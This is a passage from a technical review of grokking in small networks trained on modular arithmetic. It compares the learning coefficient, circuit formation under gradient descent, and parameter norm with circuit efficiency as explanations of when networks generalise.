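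### The cost of a table and the cost of a rule

The clearest evidence that the LLC separates memorising from general solutions comes from a hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* (Panickssery and Vaintrob, 2023). They trained one-layer networks on addition modulo p, for primes up to 53, and estimated their LLC after training. For networks that had learned the rule, the estimate was about 8p. Their theory gives a minimum of 4p for this type of network.

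To get networks that could only memorise, they replaced addition with a random table in which the order of the two inputs didn't matter. For tables of up to 25 × 25, the estimate was then almost exactly 0.8p², the number of training examples, apart from a constant offset. A lookup table has to store every answer separately, whereas the estimate for the rule grows only with the number of symbols, p. At p = 25, the two formulas give 500 for the table and 200 for the rule. Below p = 10, the formula for the table gives the lower value, so if the offset is small, memorising a small enough table would have a lower learning coefficient than learning the rule.

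The comparison is indirect because the two kinds of network learned different tasks, while the theory ranks basins within one loss landscape. These experiments did not measure the LLC of a network that had memorised addition in the same landscape as the rule. A random table is a reasonable substitute, since a pure lookup table makes no use of the pattern in the answers. But a network that has memorised addition may already contain part of the rule, which could change its LLC.

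Finished networks also differed in how many circles they used to represent the numbers. At p = 53, some had four and others had seven, but their LLC estimates were within about 10% of each other. Panickssery and Vaintrob regard this as an advantage over counting Hessian eigenvalues, which would give either zero or a number that grows with each extra circle. A measure of the algorithm shouldn't count redundant copies of a circuit, and the LLC doesn't, but it may also miss differences that matter. Panickssery and Vaintrob don't compare Clock networks with Pizza networks, so their results don't show whether the LLC could predict which of these two general algorithms a network learns.

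### Formulas for a network that squares

Cullen and colleagues derived exact expressions for a network simple enough to analyse. It has 2p inputs, K hidden neurons and p outputs, and each hidden neuron squares the weighted sum of its inputs. Each neuron therefore has 2p incoming and p outgoing weights. One of these 3p parameters is redundant, because multiplying the incoming weights by α and dividing the outgoing ones by α² leaves the output unchanged. The other 3p − 1 each count as a direction that affects the function, which gives

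λ = ½K(3p − 1)

for a typical solution, as long as K isn't so large that the neurons begin to duplicate each other's effects. For p = 53 and K = 1,024, this is 80,896. Half the number of parameters is 81,408, so the typical solution is only slightly simpler than a basin that curves in every direction.

For the memorising phase, they assume that the incoming weights stay at their random initial values and only the outgoing weights learn. The LLC then lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK, or between about 2,783 and 27,136 for the same network.

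Taken literally, these formulas rank the solutions in the wrong order, because they make the general solution almost three times as complex as the upper limit for memorising. Cullen and colleagues allow for this by noting that a trained network may effectively use fewer than K distinct neurons, in which case the smaller number replaces K. At p = 53, the general solution would have to use at most 343 of the 1,024 neurons to fall below the upper limit for memorising, and at most 35 to fall below the lower limit. The formulas also describe different sets of parameters, since one lets all the weights vary and the other freezes the incoming weights. Evidence for the ranking therefore has to come from measurements.

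### The coefficient during grokking

For their main experiment, Cullen and colleagues trained this network with 1,024 hidden neurons on addition modulo 53, using 100 random seeds, batches of 128 examples and a very weak weight decay of 0.00001. Their standard setup uses 40% of the pairs for training, or about 1,123 examples. The networks fitted these quickly but did poorly on the other pairs for a long time. During this delay, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell, while accuracy on the unseen pairs increased sharply and training accuracy hardly changed. The LLC estimate used only training data. Similar curves appeared when they varied the modulus p, the width, the learning rate and the weight decay.

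They also tracked the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, which measures the average curvature. The trace and the LLC moved closely together through the transition, both peaking before the networks generalised. So during the change of algorithm, the LLC added little information beyond ordinary curvature. The two measures diverged only after training and test accuracy had levelled off, when the LLC kept falling to a plateau and the trace began to rise.

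The trace can rise while λ falls. For example, a basin with four directions of curvature 1 has a trace of 4 and a λ of 2. If two directions become flat and the other two reach curvature 3, the trace rises to 6 and λ falls to 1. Cullen and colleagues interpret the late phase as weight decay continuing to simplify the network and sharpening the directions that still matter, without changing the network's answers. This supports their claim that curvature is an incomplete measure of complexity. It also means that the LLC can fall substantially while the network's behaviour stays the same.

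The close agreement before the split may come partly from the estimator. Cullen and colleagues multiply the average rise in loss by 30 instead of n/log n, which would be about 160 here, and they use a pull of strength 5. In a quadratic basin, a direction with curvature κ contributes ½ × 30κ/(30κ + 5) to the estimate. This approaches the correct value of ½ only if κ is much larger than 1/6. For much smaller curvatures it is about 3κ, so those directions add to the estimate in proportion to what they add to the trace. A falling estimate could therefore mean that some directions have become flat, as the theory requires, or only that weakly curved directions have become a little less curved.

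The final LLC also grew in proportion to the number of hidden neurons, although networks of every width learned to generalise. Cullen and colleagues infer that a wide network is not just a narrow one with unused neurons added. If all these networks compute the same rule, their LLC reflects how each network implements the rule as well as the rule itself. Panickssery and Vaintrob found a much weaker effect, as their estimates rose more slowly than network size. Their networks and estimation settings were different, so it isn't clear which pattern is typical. But comparing the LLCs of different algorithms is only informative when the networks have the same architecture.

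### Does a falling coefficient explain generalisation?

Cullen and colleagues use singular learning theory to address which basin a Bayesian learner prefers, but they rely on the measured curves for the question of when an optimiser moves there. They acknowledge that no complete theory links the two questions.

The usual argument for a link is that SGD with small, constant steps approximately samples from a Bayesian posterior. The temperature of the noise rises with the learning rate and falls with the batch size. With full-batch training, as in the grokking experiments of Nanda and colleagues, the temperature is zero and there is no sampling.

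A preference for one basin over another also doesn't move a network between them. On the loss x²y⁴, a Bayesian learner with enough data prefers the arm with λ = 1/4. But the gradient is zero on both arms, so plain gradient descent stays on whichever arm it reaches first. Weight decay would move the network along either arm toward the centre, but because this reduces the norm, not because of λ. Noise could also carry it from one arm to the other. How long either movement takes depends on the optimiser.

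Another difficulty is that the free-energy formula holds as the number of training examples, n, grows without limit, but addition modulo 53 has only 2,809 possible examples. The training set contains 1,123 of them, so n is far smaller than the LLC of 80,896 that the formula gives for a typical solution.

The theory also defines λ at a minimum of the population loss, the average over all possible data. A lookup table does badly on pairs it hasn't seen, so it normally isn't such a minimum. Cullen and colleagues instead apply the LLC to the training loss, since both solutions fit the training data. But this weakens the connection between a low LLC and good generalisation, which comes from Watanabe's result that a Bayesian learner's expected error is approximately λ/n. The λ in that result is the coefficient of the true solution under the population loss, so the result doesn't give the test error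 of a lookup table.

The measured curves are consistent with the LLC having a causal role, but also with a common cause that affects both the LLC and generalisation. When Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18 with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the LLC estimates fell, even though they left the penalty out of the loss when estimating. Weight decay could therefore lower the LLC and separately help a network generalise. The LLC's rise before its peak is also hard to explain if training simply drifts toward low LLC. The free-energy rule allows the LLC to rise while the training loss is still falling, because a better fit can outweigh the extra complexity, and the loss can keep falling after training accuracy has levelled off.

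The earlier measurements are similarly ambiguous. Panickssery and Vaintrob reported that their estimates during training followed the test loss. A reader commented on their post that the curve didn't show where generalisation began, and that its sharper rise at that point could be due to the falling training loss. Because a network isn't at a minimum mid-training, Panickssery and Vaintrob had restricted the walk to directions perpendicular to the gradient to keep it from sliding into a region of lower loss. They describe the resulting numbers as an ad hoc extension of the LLC that doesn't correspond to an exact theoretical value.

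Cullen and colleagues also found that higher learning rates shortened the delay between fitting the training data and generalising, and lowered the peak LLC. They suggest that large steps steer training away from complex regions, but call this an interpretation. Larger steps also cover the same distance in fewer passes through the data, which could shorten the delay even if the LLC plays no role.

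A more direct test would be to check whether free energy predicts how fast a network moves between solutions. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tried this on a network that groks modular arithmetic, using a rate formula from chemistry similar to the one Kozyrev applied to basin volume. Across the study, some experiments matched known scaling laws and others deviated from the theory. Earlier work tracked the LLC in a toy model of superposition and in small language models, but according to Cullen and colleagues, that work didn't derive the delay in grokking either.

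To show that the LLC has a causal role, an experiment would need to change the LLC of one solution while keeping the training loss, parameter norm and optimiser settings the same, then check whether training reached that solution more often or sooner. The experiments on modular addition changed the task, the width or the optimiser settings, each of which can affect generalisation in ways that don't involve the LLC.

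## The case that partly built circuits steer training

Basin width and the learning coefficient both describe the landscape around a finished solution, but gradient descent responds only to the slope at the network's current position. A third view is therefore that the algorithm a network learns depends on how fast its partly built circuits grow while there is still error to remove, and that the shape of the final basin may matter little. A circuit can have some of the right structure long before it determines any answers, and if even a weak version of it lowers the loss, each training step strengthens it a little.

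### Circuits that serve many examples

In *Hypothesis*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Pope (2022) argued that SGD favors general circuits because more training examples reinforce them. Each example's contribution to the gradient strengthens the weights that help to answer it, so a circuit that helps with a thousand examples is reinforced a thousand times per pass through the data, and one that helps with a single example is reinforced only once.

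Pope gives the example of a transformer that has to memorise two input-output pairs. It could use a separate attention head for each pair (attention heads are components that look for particular symbols in the input and pass on information when they find them), or a single head that recognises either pair and produces the matching answer. Either arrangement only memorises and would probably fail on new inputs. But both examples reinforce the shared head, while only one reinforces each separate head, so Pope expects the shared head to take over. "General" in this argument means right on many training examples, which doesn't guarantee being right on unseen ones.

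Specialised circuits have a second disadvantage when training uses small batches. A specialised head is reinforced only when its example appears, and updates for other examples can damage it in between. Pope compares this to catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses an old task while learning a new one. Noise and weight decay weaken every circuit, but general circuits recover faster, so both should favour general circuits. This part of the argument can't explain the networks of Nanda and colleagues, because they used full-batch training, which has no such gaps. The simple count of contributions still applies to those networks.

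Pope proposes that a network moves from memorising to a rule through a series of circuit mergers. For multiplication modulo p, the ordinary product xy is the right answer whenever it is less than p. With p = 97, that covers 652 of the 9,409 pairs, or about 7%. For products from 97 to 193, subtracting 97 once gives the right answer, and so on. A circuit that computes an ordinary product could therefore replace many memorised answers without implementing the whole rule, and it would also be right on some unseen pairs. Pope imagines a network midway through grokking as a patchwork of such circuits, each valid for part of the input space, which later merge into one.

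Pope thought the hypothesis was probably true but had not tested it. One proposed test would track whether a small group of neurons becomes important for more and more outputs during training. Pope conceded that such a result would show general circuits replacing specialised ones, but not that the number of supporting examples caused the replacement.

### One shared weight and a hundred private ones

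The commenter dsj gave a small example of this kind in the comments on Nanda and Lieberum's *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), the forum post that preceded the paper by Nanda and colleagues. There are 100 training examples, each with target 1. The prediction for example i is wᵢ + b, where the private weight wᵢ affects only that example and the shared weight b affects all of them. One perfect fit sets every private weight to 1 and b to 0, which is effectively a lookup table. Another sets b to 1 and every private weight to 0. This is the general solution because it also predicts 1 for an example that has no trained private weight.

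If all the weights start at zero, every prediction is too low by 1. Each private weight gets a gradient of size 1 from its own example, while b gets a total of 100 from the 100 examples. The errors shrink together, so b always moves 100 times as far as a private weight. Training stops when b and each private weight add up to 1, which leaves b at 100/101 and each private weight at 1/101, so the network is almost entirely general.

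This endpoint has the same local geometry as the others. The predictions are linear in the weights, so the Hessian is the same everywhere, with one eigenvalue of 101, 99 eigenvalues of 1 and one eigenvalue of 0. The perfect fits form a straight line that passes through the lookup table and the general solution, and the LLC is 50 at every point on it.

Changing the starting point changes the result, even with the same landscape, data and optimiser. If the private weights start at 0.6 and b at 0, only 0.4 of the error remains, and b again makes up 100/101 of it. Training ends with the private weights at about 0.604 and b at about 0.396, so the network relies mostly on its table.

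The example does not cleanly separate the effect of gradients from the effect of parameter norm. The lookup table has a norm of 10 and the general solution has a norm of 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent ends at the perfect fit with the smallest norm, even without weight decay. From the second starting point, it ends with a norm of about 6, so the small norm in the first case results from where training began.

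Adam gives a different result because it divides each parameter's gradient by its typical recent size, which cancels the factor of 100. All 101 weights then move at the same speed and stop at ½. dsj argued that weight decay would later move an AdamW network from this halfway point to the general solution, and that grokking was therefore a product of AdamW. In January 2023, dsj withdrew the argument because AdamW also normalises the gradient that resists weight decay. In dsj's test with full batches, the shared weight ended up no different from the private ones. With batches of ten, the noisier private weights ended up smaller, but the difference appeared from the start of training, with no late change that looked like grokking.

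This is a problem for the simplest version of Pope's hypothesis, since Nanda and colleagues used full-batch AdamW and their networks still learned the rule. Under Adam, the number of examples that support a weight matters less than the number of weights that support an example. If there are nine shared weights instead of one, each example depends on those nine and one weight of its own. All ten reach 0.1, so the shared weights supply 0.9 of the answer. A general circuit can therefore still dominate under Adam, though not for the reason Pope gave.

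The idea also appears in research on language models. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose that gradients shared between examples lead to shared solutions, which inherently generalise. They report that this hypothesis helps explain how circuits emerge.

### Going down two basins at once

Nanda and colleagues found that the general circuit begins to form long before test accuracy rises. From this, *Visible loss landscape basins don't correspond to distinct algorithms* infers that the early gradient points mostly toward memorisation but also slightly toward the general algorithm, so each step builds some of both. The outputs change late and quickly, when the general circuit has become accurate enough to take over without raising the loss.

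The post suggests imagining a separate basin for each of two algorithms and then adding the basins together. Each basin describes how much the loss falls as the network implements that algorithm better. A plot of the sum would mostly show the wider basin. But with many dimensions, gradient descent can go down both at once, and it may end with the better algorithm even though the plot seemed to show only the worse one.

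Two circuits that solve the same task affect each other's training, so the loss is not a sum L₁(x) + L₂(y), with x describing one circuit and y the other, in which each would follow its own slope independently. If the table contributes m to a prediction, the rule contributes g and the target is 1, the squared error is (1 − m − g)². Expanding this gives a 2mg term, so each circuit reduces the loss by less when the other is already present. The post allows for this and suggests only that the interference might be too weak to stop the second descent. The strength of the interference depends on how quickly the two circuits grow.

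Training on one task can delay another even when the tasks are unrelated. In *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), a small network was trained with Adam on two independent parity tasks, where the answer is whether the number of 1s among a few relevant bits is odd or even. One task appeared a tenth as often as the other. The network began to learn the rarer task right after it finished the more common one, which the paper calls the Domino effect. Solving one task doesn't remove the error on the other, so the delay presumably comes from something they share, such as weights or Adam's step sizes.

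### Circuits whose parts need each other

The shared weight b can reduce the loss on its own, but many circuits consist of parts that are useful only in combination. Nanda and Lieberum discuss the circuit that lets a transformer continue repeated text. Suppose the name Dursley appears in a text, split into the pieces D, urs and ley, and later D appears again. One attention head has labelled each piece with the piece before it. A second, the induction head, looks for a piece labelled D, finds urs and predicts that it comes next. Neither head helps with this prediction without the other, so both get very weak gradients at first. As one improves, the gradient on the other grows, so learning starts slowly and then accelerates.

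It isn't obvious where the first gradient toward a circuit comes from. One part may have been useful for something else before the rest existed, as a light-sensitive membrane would have been useful before the lens evolved. Nanda and Lieberum's task rules out this explanation for the circuit they studied. The input is a sequence of random symbols in which one stretch occurs twice. Only the repetition is predictable, so information about the previous symbol isn't useful by itself. Two-layer transformers still learned the circuit.

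A random walk could also have produced rough versions of both heads, but Nanda and Lieberum consider this unlikely for such a complicated circuit. They favour a third explanation, that a randomly initialised network already contains weak versions of many circuits. For example, a head that attends evenly to all earlier symbols passes on a little information about the previous one, which the induction head can use. They call this speculation, and Nanda added in the comments that it is hard to tell a circuit that was present at initialisation from one that formed by chance in the first 200 steps.

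The simplest mathematical model of such a circuit is a product uv, in which the gradient on each factor is proportional to the other factor. If both are 0.01, each gets 1% of the gradient that a single weight in place of the product would get. If both are zero, neither ever changes.

The same thing happens with whole vectors of weights. Suppose a network has to learn a table of numbers whose entries are the products cᵢdⱼ of two fixed vectors c and d, and its current guess is xᵢyⱼ. For squared error and very small steps, x changes at the rate

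(d·y)c − |y|²x.

The first term moves x toward c, but only as strongly as y already overlaps with d. The second shrinks all of x. In 100 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random vectors is typically about 0.1, so the shrinking dominates at first. The loss falls a little as the incorrect components shrink, stays level while the correct component is still small, then drops quickly once x and y are aligned well enough with c and d to reinforce each other. The delay comes entirely from the shallow slope, since there is no barrier between the starting point and the solution.

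In *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) used a multilinear model, in which parameters multiply each other but the output is linear in each one separately. They represented each skill by its own basis function and derived formulas for how a new skill emerges as training time, data or model size increases.

### A lookup table against a two-part rule

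We can combine the private weights of dsj's example with a rule made of two parts. This calculation is original to this report. Each of the n training examples has target 1. The prediction for example i is mᵢ + uv, where mᵢ is the example's private weight, or table entry, and g = uv is the rule's contribution. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors. Every mᵢ starts at zero, and u and v start at the same small value. An unseen example has no table entry, so its prediction is g alone.

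By symmetry, all table entries stay equal to a common value m, and all errors equal r = 1 − m − g. With very small steps, the rates of change are

dm/dt = r,  du/dt = nrv,  dv/dt = nru.

It follows that dg/dt = 2nrg. Dividing by dm/dt removes both the time and the error:

dg/dm = 2ng,  so  g = g₀e^(2nm),

where g₀ is the initial value of g. Training stops when m + g = 1. This gives the following final values of g:

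| Initial g₀ | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0004 | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| 0.0001 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.98 |

With n examples and a free-standing shared weight that starts at zero, as in dsj's setup, the general part would reach n/(n + 1), or 0.75 for three examples and 0.91 for ten. Making the rule a product of two weak parts lowers its share in both cases, and by far more when there are few examples.

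This happens because the rule grows only while there is error, and the table starts reducing that error first. With ten examples (n = 10) and g₀ = 0.0001, the table entries initially grow 500 times as fast as the rule. But the rule's growth rate increases with g, and it matches the table's when 2ng = 1, or g = 0.05. By then m is about 0.31, which leaves an error of 0.64, and the rule fits most of it. With three examples, the rates would not match until g = 0.17, and m would have to exceed 1 by then. The table fits the data before that happens, so the gradient vanishes and the rule stops growing.

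Rules with more parts need many more examples. Suppose the rule is a product of three equal parts, each starting at 0.01. Each part u then obeys 1/u = 100 − nm. With ten examples, g ends at about 0.0000014, and with 100 examples it reaches only 0.03. It takes about 200 examples to reach ½, whereas a two-part rule with the same starting values passes ½ with ten.

The model doesn't explain grokking's late rise in test accuracy, because g stops changing as soon as the training data are fitted. It describes only which mixture training reaches first. More data favours the rule, but the volume hypothesis predicts that too, so we can't use this effect to distinguish the two views. An experimenter could instead test the dependence on g₀ by planting a faint copy of one circuit in an otherwise ordinary starting network. The landscape would stay the same, but if partly built circuits steer training,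 the final algorithm could change.

### Curvature and volume in the same model

For every choice of u and v there is one perfect fit, with all table entries equal to 1 − uv. The zero-loss set is therefore a single smooth surface that contains the pure table (g = 0), the pure rule (g = 1) and every mixture between them. At a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian is n(1 + u² + v²). With u = v, this is

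n(1 + 2g),

or n for the table and 3n for the rule. The rule is three times as sharp, so a preference for low curvature would favour memorising.

The LLC is the same for both algorithms. If we use the n errors as coordinates in place of the n table entries, the loss is half the sum of their squares. It curves upward in n directions and is flat in the remaining two, so λ = n/2 at every perfect fit. Since the training loss is also zero everywhere on the surface, the free-energy formula gives no reason to prefer either algorithm.

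Volume without a prior doesn't separate them either. The low-loss region is thinner around the rule, but the surface has more area there, and the two effects cancel exactly. So small ranges of u and v of equal size correspond to equal volumes of near-perfect fits.

A defender of the volume hypothesis can reply that the right measure is the one Scherlis and Belrose use, which weights volume by the initialisation distribution. Under a Gaussian prior, the density falls with the squared norm, which on this surface is

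n(1 − g)² + 2g

when u = v. That is n for the table and 2 for the rule, so the prior favours the rule whenever there are more than two examples. With ten examples and a standard deviation of 1, the density is about 55 times as high at the rule as at the table. This restores the prediction that general solutions win, although it does so through the norm and not through any difference in width.

The weighted volume still doesn't predict where gradient descent ends. The squared norm is smallest at g = 1 − 1/n, which is 0.67 for three examples and 0.9 for ten. Starting weights of about 0.01 correspond to a very narrow prior, so nearly all the weighted volume lies close to that point. Yet from g₀ = 0.0001, training ends at g = 0.03 for three examples and 0.57 for ten. With three examples, the weighted volume predicts a network that relies mostly on the rule, but training produces one that relies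 almost entirely on its table. Weight decay would later move the network toward smaller norm, and *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* attributes grokking to a general solution that is slow to learn but needs less norm.

The calculation shows that the gradient can steer training toward one algorithm even when curvature and the LLC don't favor that algorithm. But the model is too small to show that volume fails as a predictor in real networks. It has only one rule, while a large network may contain very many faint versions of a general circuit, some of which start much stronger than others. A solution with a large volume might also have many partial versions near the starting point.

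### Small pieces before large ones

*The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*, a post from a 2023 research programme, argues more generally that training should favour algorithms it can assemble from small, separately useful pieces, even if a simpler algorithm exists that can't be built this way. The reason it gives is that once a network has found something that reduces the loss, improving it is easier than replacing it with something better.

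The post compares two hypothetical algorithms. One consists of two circuits, each of which needs ten correct parameters and reduces the loss on its own. The other needs only 15 correct parameters, but they don't reduce the loss until all of them are correct. Suppose we search by guessing and each parameter has an even chance of being right. Finding one ten-parameter circuit takes about 1,000 guesses, so finding both, one after the other, takes about 2,000. Finding the 15-parameter algorithm takes about 33,000, and finding a 20-parameter algorithm without useful pieces would take about a million.

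Counting parameter settings gives the opposite ranking. The 15-parameter algorithm leaves five more parameters free, so it has 2⁵ = 32 times as many settings as the two-circuit algorithm. Sampling by volume would pick it more often, but a search that keeps each useful piece would usually find the two-circuit algorithm first. Gradient descent doesn't guess settings, though, and according to the post, how easy a circuit is to learn is not the same as how many parameters it fixes.

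On this argument, a network should memorise modular addition first, because each table entry reduces the loss on its own example without the others. The rule also comes in pieces, though larger ones, since each circle of numbers gives some information about the answer, as in the Pizza network of Zhong and colleagues. The post reports that the circles in its own modular addition networks did form in sequence, but often two or three formed at almost the same time. That isn't what we would expect from a search that picks up one piece at a time, and the post doesn't explain it.

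The argument also implies that if two solutions are about equally easy, a network will learn both, at least in part. The post describes an experiment that tested this with images that each combine a handwritten digit with a pattern. Both indicate the same label, so the network could find the label by either recognising the digits or memorising the patterns. The network learned both solutions at similar rates.

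A calculation in the post suggests why the second solution keeps improving. Suppose each circuit is certain of the right label on 90% of the images and guesses among ten labels on the rest. Its average loss is then 0.1 × log 10, or about 0.23. If the two circuits' failures are independent, both fail on only 1% of images, and the combined loss is about 0.023. A network with one complete circuit can therefore still reduce its loss tenfold by learning the other. This means the valley where only one circuit works slopes down toward the point where both do, unlike the flat valleys of x²y².

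Once a lookup table is complete, the gradient towards the general rule is much smaller, because the table already gets every training example right. But the usual classification loss never quite reaches zero, so a weak general circuit can still lower it by slightly raising the probability of right answers. Rohin Shah suggests in the comments under Pope's post that each table entry may reach a probability of only about 0.95, since a single example supports it. Training can therefore keep strengthening the general circuit after memorisation, but slowly, because the gradients are small.

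### Replacing a table that already works

Weakening a specialised circuit that produces right answers, such as a lookup table, raises the loss. Similarly, merging a metal's many small grains into one large crystal would lower its energy, but the atoms must first leave stable positions, so the merger may never happen in practice. If removing a lookup table works the same way, a general circuit could be better in every respect and still never replace it.

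Daniel Kokotajlo raised this difficulty in the comments on Nanda and Lieberum's post. Strengthening a weak general circuit adds to the weights, which weight decay resists unless the network can shrink its memorised part at the same time. But shrinking that part should raise the loss if the general circuit isn't ready to replace it. Nanda replied that, surprisingly, the network does seem to do both together, since training performance depends more and more on the general circuit well before grokking. It was still only a hypothesis that the memorising weights shrink at the same time.

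In the model with a table and a two-part rule, such an exchange need not raise the loss. If g rises by 0.01 and every table entry falls by 0.01, the predictions stay the same. The general circuit can therefore replace the table in small steps, without being complete first. But the loss gradient is zero all along this path, so something else, such as weight decay, has to move the network. The exchange also requires the rule to help every training example equally. If a partial rule is right on some examples and wrong on others, reducing every table entry by the same amount raises the loss, and the network would have to reduce them by different amounts.

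Pope and Shah disagreed about how long the replacement should take. Shah had suggested a random walk much like Millidge's, in which the network quickly becomes confident once it gets close to the general solution. Pope objected that in Power and colleagues' best-known run, test accuracy rises between roughly steps 30,000 and 800,000, about three-quarters of the run. Pope argued that repeated mergers of circuits would take that long, but a lucky discovery should take effect faster. Shah answered that memorisation has left the gradients tiny, so even a sudden discovery would take effect slowly, and proposed raising the learning rate once grokking begins.

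Several people in the discussion tried this, with mixed results. In Tom Lieberum's run on modular addition, a tenfold increase in the learning rate shortened the rise in test accuracy from about 1,700 steps to 150. In Pope's runs, training accuracy dropped sharply after an increase. The network with a tenfold increase never fully generalised, while the one with a fiftyfold increase generalised sooner than normal. Lieberum found no increase that helped on permutations. Shah accepted that this counted against the proposed account. However, the runs were few and informal, and they don't establish Pope's alternative. A higher learning rate could speed up or disrupt either kind of process.

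### Algorithms without a useful partial form

All these arguments assume that an incomplete version of the general algorithm is useful. Shah doubts this for the tasks in which grokking appears. Small arithmetic problems may have only two solutions, a memorized table of answers and the true rule, with no intermediate circuits to combine. Shah thinks that most networks learn by combining shallow circuits, which would produce the smooth loss curves of large language models. On this view, grokking is the exception that occurs when networks can't learn this way.

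Computer hardware offers an example of the same problem. One kind of circuit multiplies two numbers by adding up shifted copies of one of them. Another uses Karatsuba's method, which splits the numbers into halves and saves a multiplication by reusing intermediate results. A chip designer who rewired the first circuit into the second one connection at a time would pass through many designs that give wrong answers. A large enough network could avoid this by containing both algorithms, A and B, and producing

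aA + (1 − a)B

while a falls from 1 to 0. The output is correct throughout. But this path exists only if B is already complete, so it explains how a network could switch algorithms and not how it built the second one.

Parity is an even harder case. If the answer depends on three bits, a rule that uses only two of them is right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Yet the network in *Physics of Skill Learning* learned parity tasks. This is possible because a partial circuit can have all its parts present but weak, rather than one part missing. A product uvw is zero if w is zero, however large u and v are. If all three are 0.01, the product is only a millionth, but that is enough to produce a gradient in the right direction.

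So a network with enough data and time can learn an algorithm from weak versions of all its parts, even if the algorithm is useless with any part missing. The three-part rule needed about 20 times as many examples as the two-part rule to supply half of the answer. With less data, the table would eliminate the error before the rule had grown noticeably. Power and colleagues' transformers may have failed to generalise on x³ + xy² + y because a rule grew too slowly to appear before training ended, but they may also have had no weak version of a rule to strengthen.

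## The case that parameter norm decides

A network can replace a lookup table with a rule without raising its training loss, but once it fits the data, the loss gradient does little to drive the switch. If the rule gives the same answers with smaller parameters, weight decay can drive the switch instead, because switching reduces the network's norm. On this view, training eventually reaches the algorithm that produces the right outputs with the smallest norm, regardless of how wide its basin is or how quickly the network first learned it.

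### Loss plotted against norm

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark gave an early version of this view. They trained networks while rescaling the parameters after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value, then plotted the final losses against that value. The training loss curve is roughly L-shaped, since the loss is high at small norms and stays near zero once the norm is large enough. The test loss curve is roughly U-shaped and lowest in a band of moderate norms around a value w_c.

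A network that starts with a norm w₀ well above w_c quickly finds a nearby perfect fit, where the test loss is still high. Weight decay then shrinks the norm roughly as w₀e^(−γt), so the network reaches the band after a time of

ln(w₀/w_c)/γ.

If the network starts at twice w_c, its norm takes about 69 units of time to fall to w_c with weight decay γ = 0.01, and 693 with γ = 0.001. Liu and colleagues checked the prediction on a small network trained to imitate another network from 100 examples. When its initial weights were twice the usual size, it failed to generalise without weight decay, did so late with γ = 0.03 and quickly with γ = 1. When they were half the usual size, it generalised quickly in all three cases. Keeping the norm small also almost eliminated grokking on an arithmetic task.

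This picture locates the general solutions without fully explaining why a rule should need less norm than a lookup table.

### Circuit efficiency

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) proposes an explanation based on a circuit's efficiency, defined as the size of the scores it produces for a given parameter norm. After a network gets every training example right, it can still lower the usual classification loss by scaling up its scores, which normally requires larger parameters. Weight decay limits this growth. A more efficient circuit produces larger scores with the same norm, so it should be stronger where the pressure to scale up scores balances weight decay.

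They argue that grokking occurs under three conditions:

- The task has a memorising circuit and a general circuit that both fit the training data.
- The general circuit is more efficient.
- The network learns the general circuit more slowly.

To show that these conditions are sufficient for grokking, they simulated two fixed lookup tables, a general one with right answers everywhere and a memorising one with wrong answers on the test inputs. Training changed only the strength of each table, which was a product of two weights, as in the two-part rule. The general table needed half as much norm as the memorising table but started with a much smaller weight. It began to grow noticeably by about step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising table. When they made the general table need twice as much norm as the memorising one, it never grew. When they let both tables learn at the same speed, the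 test loss fell along with the training loss, and grokking did not occur.

Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, tested the condition about speed in real networks. They measured how long small transformers took to generalise on modular division and how long the same transformers took to memorise an equally large set of random labels. Smaller networks generalised faster than they memorised, and they showed no delay. Larger networks memorised much faster. The size at which grokking began correlated with the size at which the two times crossed, but didn't match it exactly. The measured time to generalise may include some memorising, because both processes can happen in the same run.

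### Ungrokking and semi-grokking

The efficiency argument also predicts that dataset size affects which circuit is more efficient. A general circuit already works on new examples, so adding them to the training set shouldn't change its efficiency. A memorising circuit has to store each new example, so it should become less efficient as the dataset grows. The memorising circuit should therefore be more efficient for a tiny dataset, and the two should be equally efficient at some critical size.

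Varma and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113. They trained on random labels to get networks that could only memorise, and on large datasets to get networks dominated by the general circuit. As the dataset grew, the memorising networks needed more norm to produce the same scores, while the general networks needed no more than before. However, the norm needed varied considerably between random seeds, and the most efficient memorising networks needed less than the general ones.

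If efficiency decides the outcome, a network that already computes the rule should go back to memorising when its training set shrinks below the critical size. "Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" calls this ungrokking. In its experiments, networks trained on all 12,769 pairs until test accuracy was 100%, then continued training on random subsets. One set of runs used seven subset sizes between 390 and 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds for each size. On the small subsets, test accuracy fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The fall happened at almost the same dataset size for different strengths of weight decay, as the paper had predicted, because the strength changes the pressure on both circuits but not which one is more efficient. Similar transitions occurred on many other arithmetic and permutation tasks.

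Ungrokking supports the norm account more strongly than ordinary grokking does. The volume hypothesis also predicts that small datasets favour memorisation, but these networks were trained on full batches, so there was no batch noise to move them away from a rule that still fitted every remaining example.

Near the critical size, the theory allows a mixture of both circuits, which would raise test accuracy only partway. To look for this semi-grokking, the researchers trained ten seeds at each of 20 dataset sizes from 1,500 to 2,050. At least six of the 200 runs ended with middling test accuracy, and one run they show ended at 83%. Many others stayed at a middling level for millions of steps before generalising fully. In a run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million steps, stayed there for 10 million and then reached 100% as the parameter norm suddenly dropped.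 The researchers suspect that the network had found a more efficient version of the general circuit.

The critical size depended on the network's starting parameters. Networks that started from random parameters needed roughly 2,000 examples to reach about 70% test accuracy, whereas ungrokking networks kept that accuracy with 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because initialisation and training affect which circuits the network finds. Parameter norm can favour a circuit only after training has built it.

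### A slow drift among perfect fits

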